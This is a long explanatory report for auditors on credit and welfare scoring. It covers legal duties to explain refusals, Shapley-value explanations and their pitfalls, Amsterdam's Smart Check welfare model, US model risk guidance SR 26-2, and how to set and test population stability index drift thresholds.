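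This division seems sensible, because most customers could do nothing with the formula, while an authority could use it to recompute the score. The expert's list is close to what an auditor would request for a reperformance. But the Court did not say that anyone has to recompute the score, and a readable explanation may still be false if nobody checks it.

The right covers decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court had held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The Court only interprets the law, so the Vienna judges had to settle the customer's case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

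### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for a refusal. According to a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* states that the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore give "too many missed payments" as a reason without saying how many would have been acceptable. If a report from a credit bureau or similar company contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name that company (PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026)).

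Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal, despite considerable deregulation. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, reports that the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including the circular quoted above and another on refusals by complex algorithms. The wording about specific and accurate reasons comes from Regulation B, and withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in April 2026, but these changes do not concern refusal notices. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes them, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that they weaken fair lending enforcement, the rules against discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes for underserved groups.

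Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a May 2026 circular that tells lenders they must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their model is hard to interpret. The circular is unconfirmed and may be a mix-up with a withdrawn 2022 circular that had a similar number and the same message.

Some states go further. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

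The European and American rules both assume that a lender can find out why its model refused someone. This is easy with a scorecard that adds up points, but a lender whose model combines hundreds of features needs a method for working out the reasons, most often Shapley values.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised what are now called Shapley values in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In credit scoring, they divide among the applicant's features the gap between the applicant's predicted risk and an average risk.

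For example, a lender might score 36 applicants with a model that uses two features, and refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is 8% or more.

| Applicant has | Number of applicants | Predicted default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 18 | 4% |
| Missed payments only | 3 | 10% |
| High debt only | 14 | 16% |
| Both problems | 1 | 34% |

The average prediction is 10%, and the prediction for the applicant with both problems is 34%. The difference of 24 percentage points has to be divided between debt and missed payments.

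First, the method estimates what the model would predict from only one of her features. For debt alone, the software keeps her high debt and fills in the payment history of each of the 36 applicants in turn. Four of them have missed payments, so the average prediction is (32 × 16 + 4 × 34) / 36, or 18%. For missed payments alone, the software keeps her missed payments and fills in each applicant's debt. Fifteen applicants have high debt, so the average is (21 × 10 + 15 × 34) / 36, or 20%.

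The method then adds the features one at a time, in every possible order:

- If debt comes first, it raises the prediction from 10% to 18%, which is 8 points. If it comes second, it raises the prediction from 20% to 34%, which is 14 points. The average is 11.
- If missed payments come first, they add 10 points (from 10% to 20%). If they come second, they add 16 (from 18% to 34%). The average is 13.

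The shares add up to 24, and missed payments are the main reason for her high risk.

With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs through every set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when the model is given only the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

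Lenders like the method partly because the shares always add up to the whole gap, and a feature that never changes v gets a share of zero. Shapley proved that it is the only rule with these properties that also treats identical members equally and, when two games are added together, gives each member the sum of its shares in the two games. But each added feature doubles the number of sets, from 32,768 for fifteen features to about a million billion for fifty, so software for large models relies on shortcuts or random samples.

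### Compared with whom?

The lender could instead compare her with the applicants it approved, none of whom has either problem. The prediction without any information about her is then 4%. With debt alone it is 16%, with missed payments alone 10%, and with both still 34%. Debt adds 12 percentage points if it is added first and 24 if it is added second, an average of 18. Missed payments add 6 or 18, an average of 12. Debt is now the main reason, although the applicant and the model are the same.

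Both calculations are correct. Compared with all 36 applicants, her debt is less unusual than her missed payments, since 15 have high debt and only four have missed payments. Compared with the approved applicants, both problems are equally unusual, but debt raises the risk more.

The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to give as its reasons for a refusal the factors on which the applicant did worst relative to either all applicants or those who only just passed. Two lenders with identical models could therefore lawfully send the same person different principal reasons. An auditor should at least check that the lender fixed its reference group in advance and uses it for everyone.

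Another choice is how to fill in the missing features. Suppose a model takes in income and rent but ignores rent. It predicts a 30% risk for people with a low income and 10% for everyone else. Half the applicants have a low income, and the same half pay a low rent. The average prediction is 20%, so for a person with a low income there are 10 points to share out between the features. If the software fills in missing features from all applicants, income gets all 10 points. If it uses only applicants who resemble the person, income and rent get 5 points each, because a low rent implies a low income. The lender might then tell a customer that their rent counted against them when the model never used it. Such a notice would be hard to defend under Regulation B, which requires the factors "actually considered or scored".

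### Testing an explanation

An auditor who can query the model can test its explanations on a sample of a few hundred refusals.

To test whether an explanation predicts what happens when an input changes, the auditor changes the feature it ranks first, reruns the model, and then does the same for the other reasons. For the applicant above, low debt would reduce the predicted risk from 34% to 10%, while having no missed payments would reduce it only to 16%. The comparison with all applicants ranked missed payments first, so it fails this test, while the comparison with approved applicants passes. Shapley values average over many situations and don't necessarily predict the effect of one change. A failure may therefore mean that the software works correctly but the lender is using its output for the wrong purpose. The auditor also has to avoid impossible changes, such as raising someone's number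 of loans to five while leaving their total debt at zero.

**Is the explanation stable?** The same person should get the same reasons tomorrow if nothing has changed. Suppose the software saves time by estimating the averages from a random sample of 100 applicants from a large population with the mix in the table. Missed payments lead debt by only 2 points, so the order would reverse in about 7% of samples. With samples of 1,000, this would almost never happen. The auditor can rerun each explanation twenty times and count how often the main reason changes.

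Different explanation methods can rank the same features differently. Removing one feature at a time gives debt 24 points and missed payments 18, the reverse of their ranking in the first Shapley calculation. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on several kinds of model and data, including a German dataset on credit applicants. They found that the methods often disagreed, and that practitioners mostly resolved the disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since both can be wrong if, for example, the lender runs them on an outdated copy of the model.

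An accurate reason for a refusal may not tell the applicant how to get approved. Suppose the lender tells her that high debt was the main reason. She pays off the debt and applies again, but the lender refuses her because her predicted risk is 10% and the limit is 8%. She needed to know that she had a second problem to fix. The Court of Justice suggested a kind of explanation that would have told her this, based on what would have changed the result. However, many different changes may lead to approval, and the lender picks which one to mention. To test whether the notices are useful, the auditor could show real ones to a few dozen people, ask what they would do to get accepted, and run their answers through the model.

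Explanations can also be deliberately misleading, so an auditor should compare the outputs for different groups directly and not rely on the explanations alone.

For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, to run some of these tests on lending models. The team built a range of underwriting models and applied tools from seven companies, plus several open-source ones. According to FinRegLab, one check was whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same question about the same model. Some tools picked out features closely related to a refusal, but no tool was best on every test. An auditor can therefore learn little about the quality of a lender's explanations from the name of the tool, and the lender needs test results for its own model.

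*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a short paper from the same project, reports that tools that automatically searched for less discriminatory versions of a model could improve fairness measures. This matters because a lender can explain a refusal accurately and still discriminate. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reports. A notice that cites a short employment history may be true, but the customer cannot tell from it whether employment history stands in for something like ethnicity.

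### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that lenders, courts and hospitals should mostly avoid the problem by not using models that need post-hoc explanations. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, makes roughly this argument:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere. If it did, it would be an equally good model, and nobody would need the original.
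2. So the explanation is wrong for some people. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and it may not be clear which one.
3. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of late payments, complicated models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones, provided that the developers prepare the data well.
4. Therefore, in high-stakes decisions, organisations should not use a black box (a model whose workings people cannot follow) if an interpretable model performs as well.

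As a milder alternative, she suggests requiring anyone who sells a black box to also report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task.

The first two steps apply most directly to explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one. Shapley values always add up to the model's real prediction instead of imitating the model. But they compress that prediction into one number per feature, and the debt example shows how much information can get lost.

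Much depends on the third step, and credit scoring offers some support for it. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a competition that asked teams to build a black box from data on home equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead. It was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried, and FICO gave it a special award. Rudin also argues more generally that on many datasets, a large number of different models perform almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

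One reply is that a small difference in accuracy can still be expensive. If a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and switching to a more complicated model cuts the default rate from 4.0% to 3.8%, the more complicated model prevents 200 defaults a year. A more accurate model may also approve some people whom a simpler one would wrongly refuse. For text and images, no known interpretable model comes close to the best neural networks, so researchers have to study large language models after training.

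Seeing how a model works may not help people use its advice or catch its errors. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they did not make better use of its advice. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. However, estimating apartment prices is a low-stakes task, and a trained auditor may do better than someone recruited online.

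Rudin's milder proposal is close to Beckstrom's advice to test a model against others, and it seems right in most lending cases because the comparison takes little work.

Bank supervisors have started to consider how much explainability to require. *Managing Explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation of central banks), notes that most rules on model risk do not mention explainability. But the rules require documentation, validation and independent review, which are difficult if nobody can explain how a model works, and harder if the bank bought the model from another company. The paper suggests that supervisors might accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, supervisors could limit complicated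 ones to certain types of risk, or set a minimum requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

Such safeguards are a sensible way to protect a bank from its own model, but they do little for a customer who is refused credit and is still entitled to accurate reasons.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried the interpretable approach on welfare applications. When someone applies for benefits, a caseworker checks the application and may send it to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first check, to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The city gave its code and documents to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.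 The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, on the technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), on the history.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a curve for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features, and adds up the values from the curves. Anyone can see from the curve for total assets, for example, how much a given amount raises or lowers the score. The model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefit applications and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. By comparison, an earlier model in Rotterdam combined 315 inputs through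 500 decision trees, according to Lighthouse Reports.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
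| Share wrongly flagged among people who did not need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By the first three measures, the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality, but by the last it was biased against Dutch people, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures can conflict because the investigators considered a larger share of the non-Dutch group worth investigating. The figures in the table imply shares of about 60% for the non-Dutch group and 47% for the Dutch group.

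The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. If the groups differ in this way, a more accurate model can narrow the gaps between them on several measures of bias at once, but only a perfect model can close them all. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias by one measure will invariably increase it by another.

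To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. A common way to do this is to weight each case so that the outcome is equally frequent in every group. Suppose 28 of 40 people with a non-Western nationality and 24 of 60 with a Western one needed investigating, which is 52% overall. Each of the 28 gets a weight of 0.74, so that together they count as 20.8 cases, or 52% of 40. Each of the 24 gets a weight of 1.3. Among people who did not need investigating, those with a non-Western nationality get a weight above 1 and those with a Western one get a weight below 1. After retraining, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

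The city then ran a live pilot from June to August 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the cases that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

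Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The difference is 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. An auditor would need the actual counts before concluding that reweighting had caused a new bias.

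The increase in flags more likely came from the mix of cases in the training data. More than half of those cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients. Suppose half of the training cases needed investigating, but only 10% of new applications do. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Among new applications, there is one needed investigation for every nine unneeded ones, so the odds fall to 1.27 / 9, or 0.14, which is a chance of about 12%. The city would then be investigating people with a 12% chance of needing it because their score suggested 56%. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have solved this part of the problem.

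The model's 15 curves would have shown an applicant exactly which features led to a score of 0.56, but not that the score was far too high. The curves could not reveal the bias either, because the model did not use nationality or gender. The city found the bias by comparing outcomes between groups, which it could also have done with a black-box model. It missed another bias because it never compared parents with non-parents. Lighthouse Reports found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting had widened the gap.

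This does not refute Rudin, who does not claim that interpretable models are automatically accurate or fair. The city does not report comparing the model with a black box trained on the same 3,400 cases, which would have learned from the same skewed data and subjective judgements about who was worth investigating. But as with OxRec, an auditor would still have had to check the model's calibration and error rates rather than rely on its simplicity.

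The evidence on the pilot is also incomplete. For privacy reasons, the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Accounts of the design also conflict. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application in parallel. If there were no parallel reviews, the city could not compare the model and its caseworkers on the same applications, only the pilot with earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different.

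Some people had objected to the project from the start. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, got the city to drop age and several other features, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision to stop because the city returned to a process with its own biases. The city's tests had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

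## Bank models: do the thresholds catch drift?

Amsterdam ended its pilot after a few months, but a bank may use one scoring model for years while its applicants and the economy change. Banks therefore monitor metrics that should show when a model no longer fits their customers. An auditor wants to know whether those metrics would reveal drift early enough and how the bank chose the thresholds for action.

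### SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance

US bank examiners used to work from SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The three agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

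SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change.

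If results stay outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The agencies give no thresholds of their own.

Internal auditors generally should not repeat the validators' work. Their role is to assess whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow the policies. They can still reperform a control to test it, for example by recalculating three months of drift figures, without validating the model again.

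The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to work out suitable controls under their general risk management.

The agencies also write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not. The difference is small in practice, because a footnote in SR 26-2 allows supervisors to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

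### How people read the change

The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on the largest risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, according to the software vendor 360factors. Lawyers writing for the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor think that excluding generative and agentic AI from the guidance removes uncertainty and will help banks innovate. Banks had asked for a smaller change. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, responded to a White House request for comments by saying that SR 11-7 was still "an effective foundation" but needed clarifying for AI (CBA, 2025).

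The main complaint is about what the agencies left out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, is more sympathetic. It argues that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework and that existing expectations about managing risk still apply. It also argues that the guidance has changed purpose, since SR 11-7 aimed to stop banks from using bad models, while SR 26-2 recognises that avoiding models has risks too.

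Others worry about enforcement. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule with the FDIC on unsafe practices and on "matters requiring attention", examiners' notices telling a bank to fix something. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has since urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue such criticism.

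In April the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future" (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)).

In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

Even so, banking regulators were raising AI in routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. In November the OCC gave its own examiners a framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the OCC's new term for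 AI in general. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems. It suggests that banks match their metrics and thresholds to the consequences of a failure, and watch for rare harmful events as well as average performance. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards either.

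The agencies had good reason to let banks set their own drift thresholds, because no single threshold suits every model. Telling banks that they can disregard the guidance without being criticized is harder to defend. A bank with a broken drift monitor may see no losses for a year or more, and it will already have made the loans by the time its practices look unsafe.

The most useful criterion for an auditor is therefore usually the bank's own policy. If the policy sets a threshold, the auditor can test that threshold.

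### The population stability index

The most widely used drift metric in credit scoring is the population stability index, or PSI. When a bank builds a model, it divides borrowers into bands, by score or by a feature such as income, and records the share in each band. Later it compares those baseline shares with the current ones:

PSI = sum over bands of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

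Suppose each of a bank's five bands held 20% of borrowers at the start, and the bands now hold 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%.

| Band | Baseline | Current | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest risk | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Low | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

No contribution can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Growth in one band therefore can't cancel out shrinkage in another.

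By custom, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, attribute these thresholds to Lewis, who named the index in 1994. Many banks treat 0.25 as the point where they must act. With a PSI of 0.135, this bank would typically take a closer look.

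The PSI ignores the order of the bands. If the lowest-risk band had grown to 30% and the highest-risk band had shrunk to 10%, the PSI would also be 0.135, although the bank would be lending to lower-risk borrowers.

The PSI also gives more weight to changes in small bands. A band that grows from 20% to 24% adds 0.007 to the index, but one that grows from 1% to 5%, also four points, adds 0.064, about nine times as much. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small band can dominate the index and trigger a false alarm. If a band is empty in one period and occupied in the other, the PSI is infinite, so an auditor should ask how the software handles empty bands.

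Other measures can lead to a different conclusion about the same data. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an overlap statistic, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. Here it is 10 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20, or 85%, a figure that is easy to explain to a board. They also propose a weighted effect size and suggest treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. In this example it is 0.15, so a shift that is "small" by the PSI's limits would count as practically significant.

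### Why fixed limits mislead

Even without drift, a new month's shares won't match the baseline exactly, so the PSI will be above zero. How far above depends on the number of borrowers.

When the current and baseline shares are close, ln(current / baseline) is roughly (current − baseline) / baseline, so each band adds roughly (current − baseline)² / baseline to the PSI. Multiplying the total by the number of current cases gives Pearson's chi-square statistic, a standard measure of whether counts fit the expected shares. So if there is no drift and the baseline is very large, the PSI is roughly a chi-square variable with (bands − 1) degrees of freedom, divided by the number of current cases.

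Five bands give four degrees of freedom. A chi-square variable with four degrees of freedom averages 4 and exceeds 9.49 one time in twenty.

| Current cases | Average PSI from chance alone | Value that chance exceeds one time in twenty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.0095 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00095 |

With 50 cases a month, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.10 in about 29% of months, or three or four a year. With ten bands, the 50-case figure in the last column rises to 0.34, which is above the upper limit. With 10,000 cases, chance almost never pushes the PSI to 0.10, but a real shift can produce a PSI a hundred times larger than chance would explain and still fall below that limit.

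Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, object that banks use the usual thresholds without considering the rates of false alarms and missed changes. If the baseline sample is small as well as the current one, its random variation further raises the index values that occur by chance. With 10,000 cases in each period, for example, these values are twice what they would be with a very large baseline.

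A bank can also find its limit by simulation, as Du Pisanie and colleagues describe. It draws a random sample, the same size as the current one, from the baseline shares and calculates the index. It repeats this many times and takes the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The method also works for other drift measures.

Replacing 0.10 with a statistical limit creates the opposite problem in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers, in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5% and the PSI is 0.0001. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance, but hardly anyone would rebuild a model over half a percentage point.

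It makes more sense to start from the smallest change that would matter to the bank. An earlier paper by du Pisanie and Visagie, *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, proposes measuring the largest relative change in any band and comparing it with a limit that the bank sets lower when more money is at stake.

Suppose the five bands have default rates of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15%, which average 6%. If the shares change from 20% each to 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26%, the expected default rate rises to 7%. That is about 100 extra defaults per 10,000 borrowers, but the PSI is only 0.046, so the monitor stays green. If 100 extra defaults matter to the bank, its limit should be below 0.046. A limit that low is workable with 10,000 cases, because chance alone rarely produces a PSI of even 0.001. With only 50 cases, chance would exceed the limit too often, so the bank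 has to combine several months or accept that it will miss shifts of this size.

### Inputs, predictions and outcomes

The PSI tests a model's inputs or, if the bands are based on scores, its predictions. Neither test uses information about who repaid.

If the same kinds of people keep applying but a recession doubles the default rate in every band, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 30%, each band still holds 20% of borrowers. Every difference in the formula is zero, so the PSI is zero even though the bank's losses have doubled. This is concept drift, and no PSI threshold would catch it.

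The table compares this recession with the shift from the first example, in which the PSI was 0.135 but each band kept its old default rate. The AUC is calculated from the bands, with ties counted as half.

| Metric | When the bank knows it | Before | Default rates double | More borrowers in risky bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSI | Same month | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Average predicted default | Same month | 6% | 6% | 7.7% |
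| AUC | After the outcomes | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Actual default rate | After the outcomes | 6% | 12% | 7.7% |

In the recession, the model's predicted default probabilities are half what they should be, but its AUC improves slightly. In the other case, the AUC falls even though every predicted probability is still correct. A bank that monitored only the PSI and the AUC would investigate the working model and miss the broken one. In both cases, comparing predicted with actual defaults shows whether the model still works.

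The recession pattern also appears, in a milder form, in real credit data. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a model whose ranking of borrowers stayed stable while its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Shifting all the predictions by a constant removed most of the calibration error. According to the paper, this pattern does not establish why the default rate had changed.

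Average predictions can also hide drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the average may stay the same if a change in one feature raises predicted risk while a change in another lowers it. Each important feature is therefore worth testing separately, even if the score looks stable.

A drift alarm on an input still needs an explanation. *CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2007 to 2016 with later ones on twelve selected features. The PSI for the share of available revolving credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.097 in 2017, just under the lower limit, to 0.331 in 2018, well over the upper one. The PSI for the interest rate reached 0.153, and the other ten features stayed below 0.10. *CredWise* does not conclude that the model got worse, because the PSI alone cannot establish that.

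Sometimes a measurement changes even though the borrowers haven't. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a model that treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high-risk. A new lender then checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign, adding one enquiry to every file. They don't count such cases as population shift and set them aside. An auditor should still examine them, because people who are no riskier than before now get worse scores, and some may be refused credit.

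### Waiting for outcomes

Counting defaults among new loans is the most reliable test, but also the slowest. Lenders often define default as three missed payments within twelve months, so the bank has to wait a year for the count.

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans a month, and the default rate doubles for loans made from January onward. The bank won't have complete results for the January loans until the following January. By then, it will have made 12,000 loans using predicted default rates that are half what they should be.

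The bank can shorten the wait by tracking an early outcome, such as missed payments in the first three months. If 2% of earlier borrowers had missed a payment by then and 4% of the January borrowers have, the bank has a reason to worry in April, after 3,000 loans. But it has to use past loans to check that early missed payments predict later defaults. A payment holiday, for instance, could keep the early figure low while borrowers get into financial trouble.

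Even after the year is over, the outcome test is weak when there are few loans. If 100 borrowers have an average predicted risk of 5%, the bank should expect five defaults. Eight would not be unusual, since chance alone would produce eight or more about 13% of the time.

The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the model begins to overstate the risk of one group and the bank refuses most of them, the outcome data will contain few of the people whose risk was overstated.

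### False alarms, missed alarms and repeated testing

If a drift test gives a false alarm 5% of the time and a bank runs it every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, assuming the tests are independent. A bank that tests fifteen features every month runs 180 tests a year and should expect nine false alarms even without any drift, and staff may then stop reading the alarms.

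The bank can instead decide how many false alarms it will tolerate and set the PSI limit to match. One false alarm every five years, across fifteen features tested monthly, is one in 900 tests. With five bands and 1,000 cases a month, this raises the limit from 0.0095 to about 0.018, still far below 0.10.

A higher limit reduces false alarms, but the monitor takes longer to detect drift and eventually misses some of it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) measured this on simulated fraud data, using a setting k that determines how large a deviation must be to trigger the alarm. False alarms were below 0.5% even at k = 3. Raising k to 4 roughly doubled the average delay, from 18 batches of transactions to 35, and at 5 the monitor missed one drift in five.

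The paper sets thresholds of 3 for fraud and 4 for a trading example because a fraud model that drifts may start wrongly declining payments from particular groups of customers, which could break fair-lending rules, while a false alarm in trading only leads to a costly review. In the paper's fraud simulation, the drift mostly moved wrongful declines from some groups to others and barely changed the total cost, so a bank that monitored only total cost would have missed it.

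Some monitors accumulate evidence over time, which helps with slow drift. A common one is CUSUM (cumulative sum). Suppose the expected rate of missed payments is 6%, and the bank ignores the first percentage point above that. Each month it adds any excess over 7% to a running total, which falls in months below 7% but never drops below zero. Four months at 8% give totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the limit is 4, the alarm goes off in the fourth month, whereas a monthly limit of 10% would never have been reached.

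*KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor that tracked a fairness gap in clinical risk models between patients with different kinds of insurance. At the reference setting, the monitor caught 40 of 48 injected shifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and gave 27 false alarms. All the missed shifts were in one patient group, which had almost no false alarms. Nearly all the false alarms were in another group, where the monitor missed no shifts, so the single limit was too high for the first group and too low for the second.

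In a smaller check with two diseases, the monitor caught four of six shifts at every limit tested. Raising the limit eliminated the false alarms but increased the average detection delay from 1.25 to 5.25 windows of patients. The researchers advise choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrating the monitor on data from the population where it will run, rather than relying on a default limit. Banks could do the same, though many still start from the customary numbers. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) also treats a PSI above 0.25 as meaningful drift.

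### How to audit a threshold

Suppose a bank calculates the PSI of its credit score every month on about 10,000 applications, and its policy requires a review when the PSI reaches 0.25. An auditor can test this control in four steps.

**The auditor should ask why the bank chose the limit.** Someone at the bank should be able to say what change the limit is meant to catch, how much that change would cost, and how many false alarms the bank accepts. Following the industry standard is not a sufficient reason. The auditor should also ask what the metric cannot detect and which other control covers it. If the bank uses the PSI, it also needs at least one test based on outcomes.

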